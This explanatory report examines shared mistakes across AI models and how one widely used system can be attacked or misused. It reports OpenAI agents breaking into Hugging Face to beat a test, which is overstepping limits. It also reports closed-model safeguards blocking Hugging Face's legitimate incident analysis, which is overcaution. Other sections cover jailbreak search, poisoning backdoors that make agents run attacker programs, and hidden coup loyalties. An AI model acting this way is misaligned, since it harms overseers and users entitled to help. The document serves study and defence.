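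Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because test writers include wrong options that look right, and people who don't know an answer probably fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that their measure treats them all alike. Their results show that models' errors are far from independent, but not that models share more errors than, say, doctors from the same medical school.

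Kim and colleagues then estimated what made some pairs of models agree more on wrong answers. On HELM, accuracy mattered most. For two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they estimate agreement on wrong answers at about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared underlying design about 8, while a one-standard-deviation rise in both models' accuracy added about 5. So a deployer can expect some benefit from choosing a rival company's model, but the benefit may be small among the best models.

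Models sold under different brand names can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X, a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two are related. One may derive from the other, or there may be another explanation, but a customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost none.

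Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the link between accuracy and similarity with a measure that corrects for chance. It builds on an older one, which has the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 9 divided by 18, or 0.5. Zero means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues improved the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gave to every option.

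One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other companies in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This held on two broad tests and within each test's subjects.

This supports Kim and colleagues, but the two studies overlap because both used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. The more independent evidence comes from HELM and from the second test that Goel and colleagues used. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, and today's models are much better. The trend suggests that today's models share more of their mistakes, but neither study tested those models.

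### Why do better models make more similar mistakes?

Nobody has established why models make the same mistakes. Overlapping training data is an obvious candidate, since companies train on much of the same public text. A more capable model may learn the patterns in that text more completely, including the errors. A related theory is that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whoever trains them, but other researchers have recently disputed this.

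Training after the initial stage may also make models' mistakes more alike. Companies adjust their models to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which may push them towards a common style of response. Goel and colleagues found the trend was stronger in models that had gone through such training. They also found that a different underlying design may not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied.

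Another possible explanation, based on Eckhardt and Lee's argument, is that as models improve, they stop making careless mistakes on easy questions, so their remaining mistakes fall on questions that are hard for all of them. In an analysis they called preliminary, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty, so this is probably not the main explanation.

Some of the apparent agreement comes from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of those, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of them did. Some of this agreement arose because the question or its answer key was faulty. Faulty answer keys account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes of better models. If 1% of a test's official answers are wrong, they make up about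 2% of the "mistakes" of a model that scores 50%, but about 10% of those of a model that scores 90%. This effect is probably too small to explain figures like 60%.

The share of mistakes that models have in common can rise even as the number of common mistakes falls. Two independent models that each get 40% of questions wrong will both be wrong on 16% of them. Two models that each get 10% wrong can both be wrong on at most 10%, even if they always fail together. A deployer would usually be better off with the second pair. The danger is that people check good models less, so they are less likely to catch the remaining mistakes, and a second model is less likely to reveal them because it tends to make the same ones.

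### Checking one model with another

Many companies use one model to grade another's work because people are too slow and expensive. If the grader would have made the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. Graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than they were, especially models from the same company as the grader.

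Goel and colleagues found the same bias towards similar models when nine models graded written answers. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an official answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all the graders, models more similar to the grader tended to get higher marks, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

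When AI systems make similar mistakes, companies that use them can also all reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 companies chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same model, they would choose the same quarter, and 75% would get none. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview.

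Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion in this simulation, a larger benefit than the 60% figure might suggest. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject. The results also changed in a simulation of the whole job market. When every company used the same model, the applicants who got jobs tended to get ones they preferred, because those ranked highest had several offers to choose from. Companies hired the best people when each used the latest model from a different developer. Those models agreed with one another more than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

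### Errors that don't average out

Adding more independent forecasters or traders usually improves their average, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the participants are language models whose behaviour is correlated.

They divide each trade into two parts. Suppose a share is worth $120 and sells for $100. Buying because of that $20 gap pushes the price towards the true value, and they call this the corrective part. The rest of the trade is a residual, which might reflect a recent price trend, a limit on the trader's cash or something in the news. If σ² is the variance of one agent's residual and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' residuals, the average of N agents' residuals has variance

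(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the N residuals, which is made up of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging the residuals divides this total by N². As N grows, the first term of the formula shrinks towards zero and the second doesn't change, so the variance of the average can't fall below the second term. The shared term in the beta-factor formula for equipment failures sets a similar limit.

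To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model, averaged the results, and removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained. The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table shows the formula's results for different numbers of agents.

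| Number of agents | Variance of the average, with the measured correlation | Variance if the agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 7 | 0.0116 | 0.0030 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

The first few agents provide most of the available benefit. At this correlation, even an unlimited number would be only about as steady as two independent agents. Because variance is a squared quantity, halving it shrinks the typical residual by only about a third.

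The floor can include sensible shared reactions as well as shared errors. Ross and colleagues removed only the models' response to the price gap, so if all seven bought more when analysts were optimistic, that would count towards the correlation even where it was sensible. They acknowledge that a residual can be a well-reasoned response. The result shows that the models react alike to the same information, and whether that does harm depends on whether the information is right.

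Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. Capability explained between 48% and 58% of the variation in this correlation among pairs, depending on which of two general measures Ross and colleagues used. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. They conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated failure.

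The data don't fully support that conclusion. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The paper lists eight models for its experiments, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. That is too few to rule out an effect as large as the one Kim and colleagues found with hundreds of models. It is safer to conclude that capability matters a lot and that the effect of a shared company is uncertain.

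### A market of AI traders

Ross and colleagues also put agents into a simulated market with a single asset. Its true value began at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two-thirds of the way through. Some traders bought and sold at random. The researchers replaced more and more of them with copies of the same model, testing models from Anthropic's Claude family and Google's Gemini family one at a time. After each round, the price moved according to the balance of buying and selling.

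At first, the price followed the true value more closely as agents made up more of the market, and this held for all three models. Agreement among copies did no damage because the agents had an accurate signal of the value and traded on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively on the gap between the price and the true value, brought the two closest together.

Then every agent received the same eight pieces of false commentary in each round. The commentary claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30% and told agents to trade on a lower estimate. With only agents in the market, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction after neutral commentary, but after the false commentary only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did, along with 54% of Claude Haiku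 4.5's and 68% of Gemini's.

The experiment shows that agents that all believe the same false report can make a market work worse than traders who know nothing would. It provides less evidence about rival models, because each market contained copies of only one model. The commentary also told the agents what to do, so the result partly measures how readily they follow instructions in what they read. Human traders might also have sold after hearing eight unanimous analysts, but the researchers did not test any. A real market has many assets, and traders who notice a mispriced one can profit by betting against the crowd.

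To explain where the correlation comes from, Ross and colleagues divide the residual into three parts: one shared by models from the same family, one shared by all agents because they face the same circumstances, and one specific to each agent. Mixing model families reduces the effect of the first part but not the second. For example, if all traders read the same false report, using models from different companies hardly helps.

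Their theory assumes that the family parts are independent across companies. The evidence from Kim, Goel and their colleagues suggests they are not, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Mixing families would therefore probably help less than the theory predicts. Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether the same patterns occur outside financial markets.

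### Have shared errors spread to people's judgement?

A shared mistake does more damage if people adopt it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first gave 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model's error was its forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

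The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence of a common bias than it seems, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. This raises the correlation whenever questions are hard to predict. For example, two people who know nothing and say 50% to every question would each have an error of −0.5 when the answer is yes and +0.5 when it is no. Their errors would match perfectly, even if they had not influenced each other and shared no particular bias. The clearer sign of a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

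Spiro then took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each, he compared the human forecasters' combined prediction from just before the launch with the first one recorded after 1 February 2023. The predictions had moved slightly towards the models' later answers, but also towards the true outcomes, as forecasts do when new information arrives. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining shift towards the models' answers was small and could easily have been chance (p = 0.36).

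This is weak evidence that people resisted the models' errors. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he saw. The forecasters were also unusually good. They scored 0.084 on a standard measure where lower is better, while the best model scored 0.161, so they had little reason to copy a model. In many cases, the second prediction came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have built it into their work and the three models he tested did not yet exist.

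His last test suggests that the errors may have passed mostly from people to models. Before ChatGPT, people overestimated the chance of yes on largely the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions the two biases were almost identical, at about 25 percentage points. The models may have learned these errors from the same news and commentary that had shaped the human forecasts. If so, someone who asks a model for a second opinion could get their own mistake back from a source that seems independent.

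After the launch the resemblance disappeared, and the correlation fell to −0.28. Forecasters may have learned to correct for the models' overconfidence, or the later questions may have been different. With only five topics, and as few as six later questions in one of them, the change could also be due to chance. Spiro recommends a randomised experiment in which some forecasters use an AI assistant and others don't. This would show much more directly whether people take on a model's mistakes.

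## What could an attacker gain by compromising one widely used system?

The shared mistakes that Kim, Goel and their colleagues measured were accidental, but an attacker can search for such weaknesses, plant new ones, or target the software and companies around a model. The table starts with attacks that need no special access and ends with a break-in at the provider.

| Where the attacker gets in | What the attacker gains | Who is exposed | Kind of evidence |
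|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A forbidden answer, or a bad action by an agent | Users of every model that the same trick fools | Mostly laboratory tests |
| Training data | A hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | Everyone who uses the finished model | Laboratory tests |
| Software between model and user | Passwords and keys, possibly conversations | Everyone who installs the tampered version | A real attack in March 2026 |
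| Model weights | A private copy without safeguards | Mostly people outside the customer base | Reports of weak protection |
| The provider | Control of the service itself | Every customer | A real break-in at a platform for sharing models, in July 2026 |

### Inputs that mislead a model

An attacker can type a request designed to get past a model's safeguards, or leave instructions on a web page for someone else's agent to read. What the attacker gains depends on what the model is allowed to do. Neither attack changes the model, so each spreads only as far as the same trick works on other people's systems.

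Researchers usually measure how often attacks succeed against one model, or how often an attack built for one model works on another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues wanted to know how much work it would take to get past a whole group. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), is

SAR = k / M

where M is the number of models in the group and k is the smallest number of different attacks that together compromise a chosen share of them. If one attack works on all of a group of eight, SAR is 1/8, or 0.125. If each of the eight needs its own attack, SAR is 1. A low score means that the models have weaknesses in common, whatever their brand names.

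The researchers first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits, which they attacked with slight changes to the images. It took more attacks to defeat 20 programs with varied designs and training than 20 that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers then gave 20 varied programs extra training to copy the answers of a single "teacher" model. Afterwards, it took fewer attacks to defeat 85% of the group. Each program on its own was about as hard to fool as before, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the change.

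Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, routinely train them on the answers of a few leading models. To see how this affects a group of models, the researchers took eight open models from five companies and searched for doctored versions of 100 harmful requests that would get the models to help. Finding the true minimum k for each request is impractical, so they approximated it by looking for an attack that worked on as many models as possible, setting those models aside and repeating the search on the rest. They measured the group before extra training, after training on answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. They repeated this with a less varied group of six. The table shows the average number of attacks per request.

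| Group and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Half of the eight models | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| All of the six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

For all eight models, SAR fell from 0.68 to 0.51 after training on DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 made little difference to the six models, while Claude's answers made a large one, so the effect of a shared teacher is hard to predict. Even without a shared teacher, about two attacks were enough to compromise four of the eight models, so an attacker who needs only half a market has a much easier job than one who needs all of it.

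Part of the fall in k from 5.41 to 4.07 may have come from extra training that merely weakened the models' safeguards. A model that helped with a harmful request before anyone doctored it already counted as compromised, so weaker safeguards alone would probably lower k. Models did become easier to break individually. In a group of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while SAR for 85% of the group fell by 15%. Comparing these models with ones that had each copied a different teacher would better show how much of the fall came from sharing a teacher.

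The approximation, however, can only overstate k. For eight models, the estimate is at most about three times the true number if each search finds the best available attack, but it could be higher if the searches miss good ones. The models may therefore share more weaknesses than the figures suggest.

The biggest limitation is the choice of models. The groups contained six to ten open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The main search relied on access to the models' internal calculations, which an outsider attacking ChatGPT or Claude does not have.

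Variety can also help a group of models resist attack. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes tests on decision trees, simple models that classify a case through a chain of yes-or-no questions. The researchers picked trees that fitted the same data well but differed as much as possible. An attacker who targeted several at once had to choose between strong attacks that worked on few trees and weak attacks that worked on most. But the researchers selected these trees for variety, while AI companies mostly want their models to perform well.

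When an attack on a closed model becomes known, the provider can fix the problem for every customer at once. Anthropic did this after the disputed bypass that took Fable 5 offline. That incident also showed that models in public use have such weaknesses. By contrast, anyone running their own copy of an open model has to install a fix themselves.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also publish text on the internet and hope that an AI company collects it for training. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Every copy of the finished model and every product built on it would have the backdoor.

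Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which made large models look safe because they train on so much text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

That assumption was wrong for at least one kind of backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

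One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger made the model comply with such requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

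Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and users would notice it immediately. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In their related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

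#### Can a backdoor survive in an agent?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor trigger makes an AI agent issue a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

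When the trigger was ordinary text that could come up in a user's own request, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of test requests in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle-sized model and 13.1% in the smallest. When the trigger was an unusual string that the attacker would have to get into the agent's input, it worked on 10.5% in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved and scored close to clean models on ability tests, so a deployer who relied on ordinary tests would not have found the backdoor.

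The 92.7% is less extreme than it sounds. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any one of them set off the backdoor. An agent that misbehaved on only 8% of attempts could produce about the same figure, because

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93%

That would still be a serious problem for an agent that handles thousands of requests a day.

The attack also used far more than 250 documents. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the training text contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the unusual trigger, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of requests in a single training run. With 50,000, it worked on 0.8%, so the difference between the two rates is probably chance. A backdoor that makes an agent act probably needs many more documents than the few hundred the gibberish backdoor needed, at least in models this small.

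#### Getting poison into the training text

Most text that an attacker posts online never reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would survive if an attacker posted it in the comments on ordinary websites. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and filters for language and quality let through 5.5% of the pages that remained. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

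0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training text, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Getting 500,000 documents in would take nearly 400 million pages. Graf and colleagues also found that no poison placed in advertisements reached the training text.

They then poisoned small models to favour one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models learned the preference, but later clean training removed most of it, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more vulnerable after clean training. The two teams planted different behaviours in models of mostly different sizes, and the leading models are far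 larger than any they tested, so neither trend is a safe guide to a model like GPT-6 Astra.

An attacker who poisons training data could affect several rival companies at once. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in one large open training set and all of those in two others. If AI companies also use this archive for their private training sets, one poisoning campaign could reach several of them, and a deployer that bought models from two providers might get the same backdoor in both.

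Because ability tests miss backdoors, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent does. A deployer can limit what the agent has access to and have a person or a separate program approve risky commands before they run. This approval step can catch a harmful command whatever triggered it. It would help less with an assistant that only gives advice, because a subtly wrong answer doesn't look like a risky command.

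In all these studies, researchers poisoned their own models. The results show that poisoning can work in small models, but they are not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a model the public uses.

### Tampered software between the model and its users

LiteLLM lets other software send requests to hundreds of AI models through one connection. A deployer might install it to make switching between providers easier. But it also handles the keys for every provider it connects to, so it can become a single point of failure itself.

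On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that they searched users' machines for cloud and database passwords, access keys and other secrets, and sent them to a server unconnected to the company. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases, which attackers had already compromised. The attackers apparently used stolen login details to publish the malicious versions outside LiteLLM's normal release process. On the same day, Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, warned a security mailing list that the Trivy attackers seemed to be using Trivy to compromise other software too.

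LiteLLM's account describes only the theft of secrets. But a program in that position also handles users' questions and the answers they get back, so an attacker could have read or changed those without tampering with any model.

#### How long did the malicious versions stay online?

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for the British health service, puts the end at 13:38, nearly three hours after the start. The longer figure is more convincing because *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*, from the security company Integrity360, puts the discovery at 11:48, about half an hour after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. Willison (2026) quotes a check from the discovery that found a malicious version still available to download. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the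 program up to 16:00 to check whether they had a malicious version.

The discovery was partly luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* describes a bug that made the malicious code start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have continued much longer. Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Claude to help confirm his findings. According to Integrity360, the attackers then flooded the public report of the problem with spam and used stolen accounts to close it, which could have delayed warnings to other users.

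Users who had specified an exact version to install were safe, as were customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service and users of its official packaged version. The people at risk had requested the newest version or had installed another program, such as a tool for building agents, that requested it for them. CrowdStrike's customers in 2024 had much less control over when the faulty file arrived.

The number of organisations that lost secrets is unclear. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number exposed at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated processes that build and test programs. Those figures come from an AI-generated summary, and "exposed" might mean only that an organisation downloaded the software.

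LiteLLM stopped releasing new versions, replaced its login details and hired Google's Mandiant security team to investigate. It published a clean version by 30 March. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* reports that its staff and an outside firm found no sign of tampering in the last 20 versions.

Going back to a safe version of LiteLLM was quicker than the rest of the repair. LiteLLM told affected users to assume that the attackers had every password and key on the machine. The attackers could keep using any stolen password or key until the organisation changed it, even after the malicious program was deleted.

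### Stolen model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a copy of the model without paying for its training, which can cost billions of dollars for the most powerful models. They can also run it without the provider's safeguards. A provider that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and ban people, as Anthropic did when it found accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, but nobody can do that with a stolen copy. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, considers safeguards "effectively meaningless" once anyone can get the weights.

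Stealing a model's weights doesn't stop the official service or change its answers, so it wouldn't immediately make the model a single point of failure for its users. It could still harm them later, because a thief with the weights can search for attacks with the kind of access that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assumed, then use them against the official version. A government also couldn't switch off a stolen copy, just as it couldn't recall a model with public weights.

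The value of stealing a model depends on how much better it is than the models anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot says that Kimi K3, which has public weights, trails the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic overall but beats some of them at tasks such as rebuilding software projects. If so, an attacker might gain fairly little by stealing an ordinary commercial model. A model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos 5 would be much more valuable to steal.

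ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays a December 2026 Financial Times report on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies rated at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at level three can withstand ordinary cyberattacks but remains vulnerable to spies from the most capable states.

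These figures come from anonymous sources and describe how well the defences would hold, not whether anyone has broken through them. But the companies' replies don't contradict the figures. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needs more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection.

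Better protection would mean tighter limits on who can handle the weights and on how staff share research, which could slow development. A company that accepted the delay alone would risk falling behind its competitors, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Companies can also easily put off dealing with the threat because a theft might go unnoticed. A thief would copy the weights without removing the original, so no outage or customer complaint would alert the company.

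### A breach of the provider

An attacker inside the provider's own systems could copy the model's weights, read customers' data, and change how the model behaves for everyone, all at the same time. A single GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering for all its users, which gives an idea of how widely such a change could spread. An attacker would try to make a change that was harder to notice, such as slightly weaker security advice.

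*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the attack and announced it on 16 July 2026, days before OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. An intruder who replaced a popular model on Hugging Face with a tampered copy could reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards, including deployers who chose public weights to avoid depending on a provider.

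OpenAI's agents showed that such a break-in is possible. But they seem to have been trying only to beat their test, so their attack gives little idea of how much damage a determined attacker could do, or how quickly a provider would notice if someone altered a model its customers were using.

The investigation at Hugging Face showed that companies can also depend on AI systems when responding to an attack. Its staff needed to analyze the attackers' methods, but according to CBS News, the safeguards on advanced closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used models with public weights instead. A company that had only the closed models would have had to do this analysis without their help.

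## What could someone who controls a widely used system do with it?

Someone who controls an AI system as its owner can lawfully change it at any time, and the security staff work for the same company, so the owner does not have to hide from them as an intruder would. A harmful change would look like ordinary work in the company's records.

The quickest way to change how a model behaves is to edit its system prompt, the instructions that the provider places ahead of every conversation, usually where users can't see them. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), the programmer Lucas Hansen explains that an edit can change a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. One edit can reach every copy that the provider runs. It can take one person and a few sentences, whereas a newspaper owner who wanted every article to take the same line would need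 editors and reporters to go along with it, and any of them could object.

A deployer that runs its own copy of a model with public weights writes its own instructions, so the provider can't use instructions to influence that copy. Anything the provider trained into the weights would still be there.

### The changes to Grok in 2025

The best-documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot that answers questions publicly on Elon Musk's social network X. In February 2025, an employee of its maker, xAI (now SpaceXAI), added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), users found it because xAI let them read Grok's instructions, and the company removed it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone.

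The next change was much more visible. At 3:15 am Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone at xAI edited the instructions again. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in replies about baseball, video games and HBO. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show, and its reply raised the same subject. She told Newsday (2025) that someone had probably hard-coded the answer and by mistake made it appear far more often than intended.

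If she was right, people noticed the edit because it was clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have reached fewer people, and most of them would have had no reason to suspect it.

The episode lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Nearly two days after the edit, xAI called it an "unauthorized modification" that broke its policies, and said that whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also planned a team to watch around the clock for bad answers, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

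These measures did not prevent a worse episode less than two months later. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the published instructions to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed a separate update, made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought old instructions back into use by accident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's account at length. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm. At least three hours therefore passed between the discovery and the shutdown. xAI then removed lines one at a time to see which ones caused the trouble. One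 praised Grok for not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, so a hateful thread tended to produce a hateful reply. The company deleted the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new instructions.

That account is plausible but probably incomplete. The published instruction about political incorrectness came first and pushed in the same direction as the old lines, so both may have contributed. Willison, who follows AI companies' system prompts, pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of instructions that xAI had published, so anyone checking that history would have missed it.

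None of this shows that Musk ordered the changes in February or May, and xAI said it had not intended Grok's behaviour in July. The cases are good evidence of how widely an instruction can affect a system's answers and how little cooperation that takes. They are weaker evidence about how easily people would notice such changes, because the worst ones produced answers so strange that thousands of people could see something was wrong.

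### Why have people who seize power needed so many others?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a far more serious use of control in *AI-Enabled Coups*, arguing that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

The argument starts with the fact that nobody seizes power alone. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and enough of the public has to put up with it. Any of them can refuse or work slowly. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got in and voted against the decree within hours, and the country's Constitutional Court later gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

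If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer have to persuade, pay or frighten thousands of people to get their cooperation, because the machines doing their jobs would follow instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could make a coup more likely.

A head of state or military leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, possibly in the open. A government might sensibly want its military systems to obey the chain of command, but a system that obeyed the top of that chain without legal limits would also obey an order to arrest the opposition.

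Someone who leads an AI project could instead build a hidden loyalty into its systems. They would behave normally in tests and daily use, then serve that person when it mattered. In one of the paper's examples, military robots pass their security checks and later carry out a coup. The danger could grow if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, because a loyal system might give them the same loyalty.

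The remaining danger comes from exclusive access. A few people in a company or a government might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at weapons development, planning, persuasion or hacking. They could use this advantage to gain more power until they were strong enough to stage a coup. Unlike the other two routes, this one doesn't require anyone else to depend on the system, and the plan would include keeping it from the public.

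The table separates the parts of the argument that have evidence from those that are still forecasts.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Taking power requires many people's cooperation | Failed attempts such as South Korea's in 2024 | Well supported |
| One person can change a system that many people use | Grok in February and May 2025 | Documented |
| A hidden loyalty can escape outside testing | An experiment on small models in 2026 | Shown in the laboratory |
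| Insiders can have stronger models than the public | Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners | Documented, though a lead large enough for a coup is a forecast |
| AI can replace most soldiers and officials | Driverless taxis and coding agents do much narrower jobs | Forecast |
| A small group could take over a democracy this way | None | Forecast |

The argument depends mostly on the two forecasts at the bottom. Claude's work at the Pentagon was closer to that of a research assistant than a soldier, and staff there still did the planning and gave the orders. The argument is a reason to be careful about which jobs governments hand over to AI, but it does not show that anyone could overthrow a government with today's chatbots.

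### Can a hidden loyalty escape testing?

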